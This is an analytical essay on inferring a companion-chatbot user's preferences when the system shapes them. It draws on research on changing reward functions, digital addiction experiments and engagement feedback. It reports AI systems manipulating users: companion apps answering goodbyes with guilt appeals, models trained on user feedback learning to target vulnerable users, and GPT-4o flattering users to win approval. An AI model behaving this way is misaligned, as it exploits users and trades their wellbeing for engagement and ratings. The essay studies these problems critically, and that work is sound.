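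Contact is a good measure of lasting connection, as long as the company doesn't turn the count into another target and prompt Ruth to make calls that neither she nor Ana enjoys. It is a poorer guide to the other two standards. Ruth could see people four times a week and still feel lonely, and her diary wouldn't show it, so the analyst still has to ask her how her evenings feel.

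## The case that there is no fixed objective to recover

The positions described so far differ on whether an analyst can find Ruth's objective, but they share the assumption that it stayed the same while the chatbot's share of her evenings rose from 50% to 88%. The rise might instead mean that six months with the chatbot changed what she wants. In that case, no single reward function produced all the behaviour in the record.

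If Ruth's wants changed, combining the months is a mistake. Suppose the analyst pools equal numbers of evenings from the first month and the sixth. The chatbot's share is then 69%, and the naive calculation estimates that Ruth prefers it to Ana by ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.8 units. But on this account she was indifferent in the first month and preferred the chatbot by 2 units in the sixth, so the estimate is wrong for both months.

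*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological evidence that choosing an option can make people value it more. This happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as it may have been for someone who began by dividing her evenings equally.

### A model in which rewards change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process to people whose rewards change. The actions in their model are the AI system's, and the person evaluates them. Instead of one reward function there is a family of them, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's cognitive state. This includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition rule gives the probability of the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world:

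T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, an action can change both what happens next and the standard by which the person will judge it. In each cognitive state, the person also has a view about every transition, including those that occur when she is in a different state.

In an invented example, Ruth's chatbot spends each month either sending her nightly messages, which the company has tuned to bring her back, or staying quiet until she writes. After a month of messages she has the tastes of "late Ruth", and after a quiet month she has those of "early Ruth". Early and late Ruth value each kind of month as follows.

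| | Chatbot stays quiet | Chatbot prompts her |
|---|---|---|
| Early Ruth | 1 | −4 |
| Late Ruth | −2 | 5 |

Early Ruth gives −4 to every month of prompting, even the months when she would have become late Ruth and enjoyed it. She would score six months of prompting at −24 and six quiet months at 6. Late Ruth would score them at 30 and −12.

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Unlike the analyst in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, who doesn't know what Ruth wants, the analyst here knows exactly what each version of Ruth wants and still can't say what would serve her.

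### Eight notions of alignment

A designer has to decide whose judgement counts in each month. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, which they call notions of alignment. These notions give the following results for six months of the example.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Starting with early Ruth | Starting with late Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth as she is in each month | Prompts | Prompts |
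| Final reward | Ruth as she is at the end | Prompts | Prompts |
| Myopic reward | Ruth as she is now, with later months ignored | Stays quiet | Prompts |
| Initial reward | Ruth as she is at the start | Stays quiet | Prompts |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Ruth the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Natural shifts reward | Ruth as she would have been if the chatbot had stayed quiet | Stays quiet | Prompts for a month, then stays quiet |
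| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth as she is, provided her tastes develop as if the chatbot had stayed quiet | Stays quiet | Stays quiet |
| ParetoUD | Both, and each can veto anything worse than a quiet chatbot | Stays quiet | Stays quiet |

Real-time reward can favour making a person easier to please, even though it sounds fair to let her judge each month as she lives through it. Early Ruth dislikes the first month of prompting (−4) and late Ruth enjoys the next five (+25), for a total of 21, whereas six quiet months total 6. Prompting scores lower than staying quiet over two months, but higher over three or more.

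Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people who have two possible reward functions and can't undo the change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than any they could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come close to using real-time reward.

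Final reward is even more permissive, because early Ruth's objections don't count. One month of prompting is enough to make Ruth approve of it. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar, since people rate replies after reading them. A model can therefore earn a good rating by flattering the reader or hiding information.

Making the system ignore the future removes its incentive to change Ruth for later gain, but this doesn't help once she has changed. It can also keep the system from accounting for the later harms of its influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes readers trust the service less afterwards. A system that planned further ahead would avoid it.

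Sticking to one version of the person is not always safer. Initial reward protects early Ruth only if the company learns her preferences before it starts prompting her. If it learns them in the sixth month, the system will be optimised to keep her as late Ruth, even if she starts to drift back on her own. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Relying on the initial judge can also lead the system to change the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves this ambition would make him a poet and keep him one. Similarly, if early Ruth longed to be someone with a full social diary, an assistant could keep filling it long after she had come to dread visitors.

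The term "privileged reward" covers any method that treats one reward function as the correct one. Carroll and colleagues include in this category the work by Evans and colleagues on correcting for biases such as temptation. That work may still be useful, but an analyst who removes the later Ruth's craving from the planner has already decided that the later Ruth isn't the right judge.

The most cautious notions use a quiet chatbot as their baseline. Natural shifts reward lets Ruth's tastes develop as they would have without the chatbot's prompting, although it can still turn the man into a poet when he will hate being one. Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence on her tastes. ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) allows influence if every possible version of the person judges the result at least as good as inaction. Inaction always passes this test, however much the later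 Ruth would dislike it. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would probably lead to inaction in most real situations.

### The same numbers with a different story

Doing nothing has a drawback too. Suppose the chatbot can encourage Ruth to go to choir practice. When she is tired and low, she hates the encouragement and values a month of it at −4. After a month of singing, she values the encouragement at 5 and wouldn't want it to stop. The table of rewards is the same as before, with choir reminders in place of the nightly messages. Both constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD would keep the chatbot quiet, so Ruth would never join.

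Carroll and colleagues make this argument with two formally identical cases. In one, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would have hated this beforehand but will be glad of it afterwards. In the other, a system can nudge Diana to exercise. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. But a rule based only on the states, actions, transitions and rewards must give the same answer in both cases.

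One could answer that the descriptions are incomplete because they omit that Bob ends up believing falsehoods and Diana ends up fitter. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt, probably rightly, that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that talks to people about their whole lives. Anyone who gives this answer also concedes that facts about truth and health, rather than preferences, would settle the matter.

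An economist might try to restore a single objective by treating Ruth's tastes, θ, as part of her circumstances, much as Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction treats the stock of past use. There would then be one reward function, which depends on both the state of the world and θ. Carroll and colleagues reply that the natural way to do this, evaluating each month by Ruth's θ in that month, is the same as using real-time reward.

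They also prove that any of their notions that scores whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with one unchanging reward function, if the state includes everything that has happened so far. An analyst can therefore always write down a single objective for Ruth, but he must first choose between early and late Ruth, and her record doesn't determine that choice.

### Preferences about preferences

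Ruth may have a view about which changes in herself she would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones by their causes alone, because people are sometimes glad that a recommendation changed their tastes. The system also needs information about their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences.

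Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a meta-preference against a taste they have now. A conative preference concerns future tastes. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Ruth might be happy to grow fond of the chatbot because it had helped her, but object if she grew fond of it because a company had tuned it to have that effect.

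Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such views directly, since its reward functions assign values to events but not to changes from one reward function to another. If the model included these views and early Ruth put a value of −20 on turning into late Ruth, the real-time total for six months of prompting would fall from 21 to 1, and the chatbot would stay quiet. But late Ruth might put a value of 20 on having changed, and the designer would again have to choose between early and late Ruth.

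An analyst could infer some meta-preferences from behaviour. A lock on the app suggests that Ruth doesn't want to want the chatbot at nine o'clock. Interpreting this evidence still requires a planner, because someone might install a lock just to save the phone's battery. Asking is more direct. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could show people what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct it. It could also ask for consent before serving something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers. Ruth's chatbot might tell her that people who use a certain mode for a month tend to ring their friends less, though the company would first have to know that this was true.

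The proposal depends on meta-preferences being harder to influence than preferences. Ashton and Franklin say meta-preferences are more stable. In their example, a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They offer no measurements, and concede that a recommender might also try to change meta-preferences. How easy that would be is an open question. A companion chatbot has better opportunities than a film service, because it can talk to Ruth every night about what sort of person she is. By the sixth month her meta-preferences may have changed too, so that she is proud of no longer chasing people who take a day to reply.

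Appealing to higher-level preferences doesn't solve this. Ashton and Franklin allow preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, but a conversation can influence any level Ruth can talk about.

Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences as limits on how a system may change people. One limit depends on whether the person would reject the course of events, judging by her final preferences. On its own, it has the same weakness as final reward, since by the end Ruth approves of how she got there. Another limit caps the conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. A chatbot could satisfy it by weakening Ruth's wish for friends until nothing conflicted with the nightly hour. Their framework also aims to bound manipulation, and Ruth's protection would have to come mostly from that limit.

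### When circumstances shape what people want

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. Jon Elster's best-known illustration is the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue against measuring well-being by whether people get what they want, since deprived people may learn to want less.

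Ruth's case could fit this pattern. Ana replies less and less, and Ruth decides that she never much liked phone calls. She now wants what is available, and she is content. If her preferences adapted in this way, her contentment is poor evidence that the chatbot has been good for her.

Ruth's standard for judging people may also change. Sanwoolu's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is* warns that widespread AI companionship could lead people to value availability and responsiveness in a partner above other aspects of love. The warning is speculative and not backed by data. If it is right, Ruth's later low opinion of Ana partly reflects a comparison with an AI companion that is always available.

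Adaptation isn't always a loss, though. Someone who moves to a village and learns to love quiet evenings has also adapted, and few people would say she has been wronged. To call Ruth's new tastes sour grapes, the analyst needs some reason beyond the fact that they suit her circumstances.

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences raises a different difficulty. People can't fully appreciate these experiences in advance, and having them changes what people care about. Having a first child is a standard example, and Ashton and Franklin mention chronic illness. If a long relationship with an AI companion were transformative, Ruth would at first be judging something she didn't understand, and later she would judge it by values it had given her. Many people's use of a chatbot is probably not transformative, but when it is, the analyst can't treat the first month as a neutral baseline.

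Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish two kinds of preference change. Suppose Ruth has learned that Ana dreads the phone and would rather write. Ruth now wants what she would have wanted earlier with better information, so an analyst can try to infer her informed preferences. But if Ruth has adapted to an addictive environment, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. Weighting a person's past, present and future selves doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the weights.

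Their broader criticism is that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a system that treats preferences as basic cannot check whether something improper shaped them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the complaint that current methods for training language models treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

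Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants, and leaves hard choices to them. It gives weight to the person's values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and allows those values to change without manipulating them. A chatbot that made Ruth feel guilty for saying goodnight would fail this standard, and we could tell without knowing her reward function. The standard gives less guidance when the influence is milder. Whether a warm nightly greeting is kind or manipulative depends on which influences are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this isn't obvious.

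### Wellbeing that does not depend on current wants

This may matter less if what is good for Ruth doesn't depend on what she wants at the moment. An analyst can measure lasting connection the same way in both months. If four friends would have helped her in the first month and only one would in the sixth, she has lost connection, whatever she thinks of it in either month.

This is a good reply, and a changing objective is much less of a problem for anyone who accepts that standard. Felt experience also works fairly well as a standard when tastes change, since Ruth can report how an evening felt whether or not she used to want such evenings.

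Loneliness scores are less independent of her wants, because they can fall either when she finds more company or when she comes to want less. An analyst could tell the two apart by asking separately how much company she has and how much she wants.

Kanwal and Tran define their target as a person's true experienced wellbeing, which combines objective aspects of a good life with the satisfaction of preferences. They say nobody can observe it directly. This definition brings back part of the original problem, because what satisfies Ruth's preferences changes with her tastes, and someone has to decide how much preference satisfaction counts.

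The reply also changes the task. An analyst who counts Ruth's friends is measuring her life against a standard he has chosen instead of inferring her aims from her behaviour. He can't use that standard to determine her considered preference, which is by definition what Ruth herself would choose on reflection. Early and late Ruth might both reflect carefully and still disagree.

### The paternalism objection

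Late Ruth can fairly object that nobody consulted her. She is an adult who likes her evenings, and an analyst who says she is doing badly because she sees fewer people is imposing his own idea of a good life. Some people are happy with very little company, but judged by their number of friends, they would all seem to be doing badly. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry about Diana, who may be right to want to be left on the sofa.

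One answer is that no option is neutral. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system that structures people's interactions makes some actions easier and others harder, and so influences what people come to want. The company has already spent six months choosing what Ruth sees at nine o'clock. The lack of a neutral option weakens the case for leaving the service as it is, but it doesn't show that the analyst's standard should replace the company's.

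They also point to public health, where institutions consider it legitimate to intervene on preferences shaped by addiction or misinformation. Bioethicists similarly distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. If Ruth were addicted, this would justify some interference. But her record can't establish that she is, and assuming so because the analyst dislikes her choices would be the mistake described in the objection.

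Even a person's own instructions may not settle what they want. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Similarly, if Ruth asks for a lock early on and later asks for it to be removed, obeying either request means overruling the other.

The most convincing answer is to apply the standard to the company instead of to Ruth. If the company stops training its model to increase return visits, or stops sending messages at nine, she can still open the chatbot every night and talk for as long as she likes, so nobody has overruled her. Locking her out for the sake of her friendships would need a much stronger justification. A measure of wellbeing that is too crude to decide how one person should spend her evenings may still be good enough to show that a feature leaves thousands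 of users with fewer friends.

### Telling a hidden objective from a changed one

Ruth's objective may have stayed the same while a growing craving pulled her behaviour away from it, or the objective itself may have changed. The rise from 50% to 88% fits either account. Craving may have grown from 1 unit to 3 while Ana stayed worth 1 unit more to her than the chatbot, or the chatbot's value relative to Ana may have risen from 0 to 2 with no craving.

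Other evidence could separate the two accounts.

| Evidence in the sixth month | If craving hides her objective | If her objective has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans she makes at breakfast | Still favour Ana about as much as before | Favour the chatbot |
| Offer of a free lock that works | She may well accept | She has no reason to accept |
| Being shown how she spent her evenings | Surprise or regret | Little of either |
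| Choices away from the phone, such as whether to move nearer to friends | Much as before | Shift away from friends |

The analyst would first need to rule out ordinary inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices twice in every session, over three to five sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed between 6 and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and each person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart.

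Repeated questions would give the analyst a baseline for Ruth. If her answers differed 15% of the time within one sitting, a 15% difference between months would not be evidence that her preferences had changed, but a 40% difference would need another explanation. However, a craving that always biases her answers in the same direction isn't noise, so the baseline wouldn't help the analyst distinguish it from a real change in what she wants. Keswani and colleagues stress that choices alone don't show why people's preferences changed. In their study, some people had come to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others had become more erratic.

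A break from the chatbot would help, but the result could be hard to interpret. If Ruth's old wishes returned after a month, craving might have been hiding them, or a month of seeing Ana might have changed her back. The same uncertainty applies to Allcott and colleagues' participants, who valued Facebook less after a month away. If Ruth's new tastes lasted, they might be her own, or the craving might be slow to fade.

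The evidence is therefore better at revealing a hidden objective than at confirming that an objective has changed. When Ruth plans to call Ana and asks for a lock but still opens the chatbot, something is pulling her away from an aim she still has. When her plans, answers and behaviour all favour the chatbot, her objective may have changed, or her attachment may have distorted all three.

The analyst could judge the change in Ruth better if he had asked her in her first week what she wanted from her social life and which changes in herself she would welcome. She might have said that she hoped to need people less, or that this was what she feared most about living alone. Her answer wouldn't bind her six months later, but it would show whether she had changed in a way she once hoped to.

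## Can the effect of addictive feedback be measured and removed?

By the sixth month, Ruth's behaviour suggests that she values the chatbot 2 units more than Ana. If the analyst could show that the company's tuning added 3 units to this difference, he could subtract them and conclude that Ruth values Ana 1 unit more than the chatbot. He would need a good estimate of what the feedback added, but not a complete model of how Ruth decides.

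To do this, he has to find out how much the feedback changed what Ruth did and show that the change brought her no benefit. An experiment can measure the change without showing whether it benefited her.

### Why ordinary logs give the wrong answer

Suppose the chatbot messages Ruth just before nine on some evenings, and each message makes her 10 percentage points more likely to open the app. The chatbot tends to message her when she has seemed low in recent conversations, which is when she is more likely to want company anyway. Suppose also that she is low on half of her 100 evenings.

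| Evenings on which Ruth opens the chatbot | With a message | Without a message |
|---|---|---|
| Low evenings | 36 of 40 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Good evenings | 5 of 10 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All evenings | 41 of 50 (82%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

An analyst who looks only at the bottom row will estimate the message's effect at 34 points, more than three times its true size. The rest of those 34 points comes from Ruth's mood. If the log records her mood, he can correct the error by comparing evenings with and without the message on which her mood was the same. But the more closely the service matches its messages to her low moods, the fewer such comparisons he has. If it sent the message on every low evening and on no good one, he would have no low evening without a message, however much data he collected.

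The error can also go the other way. If the service messages people when they start using it less, the messages will coincide with periods of low use, and the analyst may conclude that the messages put Ruth off.

He needs variation in the feedback that is unrelated to what Ruth needs that evening. If the company tossed a coin each night to decide whether to send a message, the evenings with and without one would contain the same mix of moods. She would open the app on 70% of the evenings with a message and 60% of those without. An outage could also provide this variation, as long as nothing else changed her evenings at the same time.

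Even if the messages were sent at random, we wouldn't know what those 10 points mean. The message may trigger an urge, or it may remind Ruth of a conversation she was looking forward to. The 60% still reflects the company's influence, because one evening without a message doesn't undo six months of habit.

### Paying people to stop and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) designed a field experiment to separate habit formation from self-control problems. They define digital addiction as a combination of the two, where habit formation means that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems mean that people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded their phone use for several months in 2020. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat,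 YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

The researchers randomly offered a quarter of the participants a bonus for using these apps less. For three weeks it paid the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour of use avoided, and people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Because the bonus was assigned at random and had ended, the remaining difference measures habit, the lasting effect of the earlier reduction in use.

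Separately, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Using it was optional and unpaid. New limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override them immediately. Voluntary limits, like a lock that Ruth puts on her own app, are evidence of a self-control problem. About 89% of this group set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

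The experiment also tested whether people plan ahead, by telling participants about the bonus three weeks before it started. A person who takes habit into account would cut down early to make the bonus easier to earn. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, but they cut down early by only 12% as much as the model predicts for people who fully allow for habit. This is evidence against using Becker and Murphy's rational addict as the planner for social media, at least over a few weeks. The control group also underestimated its own future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded people how much they had been using the apps.

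### How the experiment yields a share of use

To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, Allcott and colleagues needed a model. In it, past use builds up a habit stock s, which changes from one three-week period to the next according to

s′ = ρ(s + x),

where x is current use and ρ sets how much of the habit survives. In the moment, people act as if each hour were worth γ dollars more than they had judged it to be beforehand. In the simpler version of the model, people ignore the future effects of habit, and their use is

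x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ)/(−η).

Here ζ sets how much the habit raises the value of another hour, and ξ is the apps' basic appeal. The price of an hour, p, was $2.50 under the bonus and zero otherwise. The slope η is negative because each further hour is worth less than the one before.

The experimental results determine the unknowns one at a time. A price of $2.50 reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so η is −2.50/0.93 ≈ −2.68. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks, so γ is 2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 per hour. A tax of that size would reduce use to what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. The fading of the bonus effect gives ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3.

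Habit increases the effect of temptation on app use over time. Without temptation, people would use the apps less, which would weaken the habit and reduce their use further. In the model, removing temptation cuts use by 24 minutes a day at first, and by 48 minutes, or 31% of average use, once the habit has weakened.

The estimate assumes that demand is linear, that habit fades by a constant proportion, and that the limits remove all temptation. The last assumption is cautious, because the true effect would be larger if the limits removed only part of it. Most of the paper's alternative estimates are also higher. On the other hand, the participants had volunteered, during a pandemic, and the researchers had guided them through setting their limits.

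One result fits the model badly. If habit amplifies temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the tool, or that habit responds differently to limits than to prices. Half of the 48 minutes comes from this amplification, so the 24 minutes they observed directly are better supported than the 31% estimate.

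The average is also a poor estimate for any one person. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. An analyst who subtracted 31% from Ruth's use would probably remove too much or too little.

### What the experiment cannot reveal

The model also includes a term, φs, for the direct effect of past use on how well off a person is now. It would be positive if earlier use had built friendships and negative if it had weakened them. Allcott and colleagues say they can't identify φ, so they can't do a full welfare analysis. They note that after a longer period of lower use, people might feel more at peace or might regret losing online contact with friends and family.

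This gap matters for Ruth because φ would capture the effect of her evenings on lasting connection. Suppose six months with the chatbot have left her with fewer friends. Tonight's choice can't change those six months, so if she ignores the future, φ doesn't affect what she does. She would behave the same way if those months had brought her more friends. A randomised experiment doesn't help, because it can only reveal things that influence behaviour. The analyst would have to measure her friendships directly.

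An analyst who trusts Ruth's plans at breakfast over what she does at nine is making a normative assumption. The researchers make one too, though most of the participants who set limits would presumably accept it.

Finally, the researchers varied payments and limits but did not change the apps' feedback. Some of the 31% might remain even if no company had ever tuned its service to keep people using it. In their policy brief, they describe distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones as a key challenge, and call for researchers to have access to the platforms' data.

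### Learning from likes

Likes are a convenient form of feedback to study because researchers can count them. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They adapted a model of how rats press a lever for food. In the model, a person compares the likes each post receives with what they have come to expect, then adjusts how long they wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes, and people miss more by waiting when likes are plentiful. On Instagram, the gaps between posts were about 18% shorter when a person's estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low, a difference of roughly eight hours.

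Likes and posting could rise together for other reasons, such as an exciting holiday, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they controlled the likes that 176 people received while posting memes for 25 minutes. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19. The likes changed people's behaviour even though they varied independently of what people needed.

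The model, though, assumes that likes are the reward and estimates how people pursue them, while reward inference has to find out what the reward is. The analyst wants to know whether Ruth values the warm reply that brings her back. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly address whether intense social media use is maladaptive.

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, added a habit component, which keeps a person posting at their recent average pace however many likes they get. Among 2,696 Twitter users, models that combined habit with reward learning fitted best, and frequent posters relied more on habit. The researchers found no significant relationship between wellbeing and either the weight of habit in people's posting or how quickly people learned from likes. A single wellbeing questionnaire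 can't establish that these habits are harmless, but given this result, a large habit component is not in itself evidence of harm. Someone who posts a photograph of her garden every morning because she enjoys it would also look habitual, so subtracting the habit component could remove evidence of something she wants.

Feedback can affect how people feel without a matching change in what they do. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the model of Lindström and colleagues to Instagram data. They estimated that adolescents' learning rate from likes was 44% higher than adults', although the difference was small compared with the variation within each group. In a separate experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. But the drop did not affect the two groups' posting speeds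 differently, so the difference in mood could not have been inferred from a log of posts.

Other researchers have applied reward inference to social media users directly. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a form of noisy rationality to infer what Reddit users are implicitly maximising, so it has the same weakness as the naive calculation. *Can A User Anticipate What Her Followers Want?* (2019) estimates what drives people's posting from their followers' feedback, and assumes that the posts do not change what the followers like. Ruth's analyst can't assume that her chatbot hasn't changed what she likes, because that is part of the dispute.

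### Changing what the chatbot does

The most direct way to measure a feature's effect is to remove it for a random group of users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied one such feature. It found that popular companion apps met more than a third of farewells with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they were about to miss. When De Freitas and colleagues reproduced these appeals in controlled chats with about 3,300 US adults, the appeals increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the increase.

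An analyst who treated those extra minutes as a sign of value would therefore be wrong. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for someone who had talked to the same companion every night for six months. A longer goodbye also doesn't mean that someone will come back the next day. The appeals increased people's stated intention to leave the app, so a company that judged them by session length would miss the risk of losing users.

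A trial like this could distinguish the two versions of Ruth in Kleinberg and colleagues' session model, who both average 11 replies per session. If the company removed everything that keeps her there on impulse, on a random half of her evenings, the Ruth who wants a long talk would stay for an average of 10 replies on those evenings, and the Ruth who wants a short one would stay for 2.

Removing only some of the pull would still help distinguish the two Ruths. If the chance that the impulsive part keeps her going fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the average session of the Ruth who wants a short talk would fall from 11 replies to 6. The other Ruth's average can't fall by more than 1, because she overstays by only 1. This inference assumes that the feature affects only impulse. If Ruth also finds a warm goodbye comforting, some of the fall would come from losing that comfort. The experiment also wouldn't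 measure how much she values each reply she wants.

Accounts from users can suggest which features to test. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to AI chatbots or worried that they were. Karen Shen and colleagues, who presented the study at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, found three main patterns: fantasy role play, emotional attachment and endless rounds of questions. Contributing factors included loneliness and the chatbots' agreeableness. The researchers also note that Character.AI warns people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared". For people who had become attached, building relationships offline helped most.

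The posts are evidence that some users feel unable to stop, and one person described deleting the app and downloading it again each time. But the people who wrote them already believed they had a problem, so the study can't show how common such problems are or how much any feature contributes to them. If lonely people use agreeable chatbots more, that may be because they seek them out or because the chatbots keep them lonely. Randomly varying how agreeable a chatbot is, much as Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, would help to separate these explanations.

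### Inferring how the chatbot responds

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied reward inference to the chatbot's half of the conversation, using about 47,000 turns between real users and GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika. A language model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress about an outside event, distress from within, or a request for help. It sorted each chatbot reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. The study then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how likely the chatbots were to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

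When users expressed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. Over four weeks of conversations, the probability that GPT-4.1 answered such distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The probability that it set boundaries, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week, but few of these additional replies challenged what the user had said.

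Differences between the platforms are hard to interpret because users donated the Character.AI and Replika transcripts, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study. The Character.AI results also combine many user-created characters, which may explain why no response was dominant.

The method infers a reward function that would explain the chatbot's replies, but Chu and colleagues state that this is not the objective its company trained it on. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to chatbots as well as people, so a policy of asking many follow-up questions could come from a company that wants users to feel heard or from one that wants them to keep typing. Overall, the inferred policy predicts new conversations about as well as a smoothed count of how often each reply follows each kind of message. It does better mainly in rare situations, which include some of the most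 sensitive ones.

Knowing the policy still helps the analyst in two ways. It shows him how the chatbot tends to reply, which he needs to know to work out what Ruth expected from opening the app. It also lets him correct for feedback that depends on her needs. In the earlier example, the service sent a message on 80% of low evenings and 20% of good ones. If he knows these probabilities and Ruth's mood, he can give more weight to the rarer combinations. Each good evening with a message counts for 1/0.2 = 5 evenings, and each low evening with a message for 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted shares are 70% with a message and 60% without, the same as if the company had tossed a coin to decide whether to send one.

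The same method could work for the chatbot's replies, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even for the same input, whether Ruth gets a question or a piece of advice depends partly on chance. A company that stored the probabilities of these choices would have thousands of small experiments in its logs. The policies that Chu and colleagues inferred are too coarse for this purpose. They depend only on the category of the user's latest message, although the researchers found that the chatbot's previous reply also helps predict its next one. Two messages in the same category may also come from people with very different needs.

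### When the system acts on its inference

So far the analyst has only observed the behaviour. If the company uses his estimates to tune the chatbot, those estimates will influence what he observes next.

In an invented example, two users are both indifferent between the chatbot and a friend. Over their first 20 evenings, one happens to open the chatbot 11 times and the other 9 times. The naive calculation gives differences of ln(11/9) ≈ 0.2 and −0.2. Each month, the service changes its pull on each user by half the estimated difference. Even if every later estimate is exact, by the sixth month the first user will open the chatbot on 62% of evenings and the second on 38%. The service will appear to have discovered that the users want different things, but it will only have amplified the chance difference in their first 20 evenings.

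Training a model on user feedback can create a similar loop. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Further safety training and filtering out bad replies sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation more subtle.

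Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often this happens in deployed chatbots. But it does reveal a problem with measuring the average effect of feedback. If a change in training keeps 2% of users talking for an extra 20 minutes a day and has no effect on anyone else, the average rises by only 0.4 minutes, so a trial could easily miss the effect on the people it matters to most.

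OpenAI encountered a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The trials provided the right kind of variation, but they measured approval, which flattery can raise without benefiting the user.

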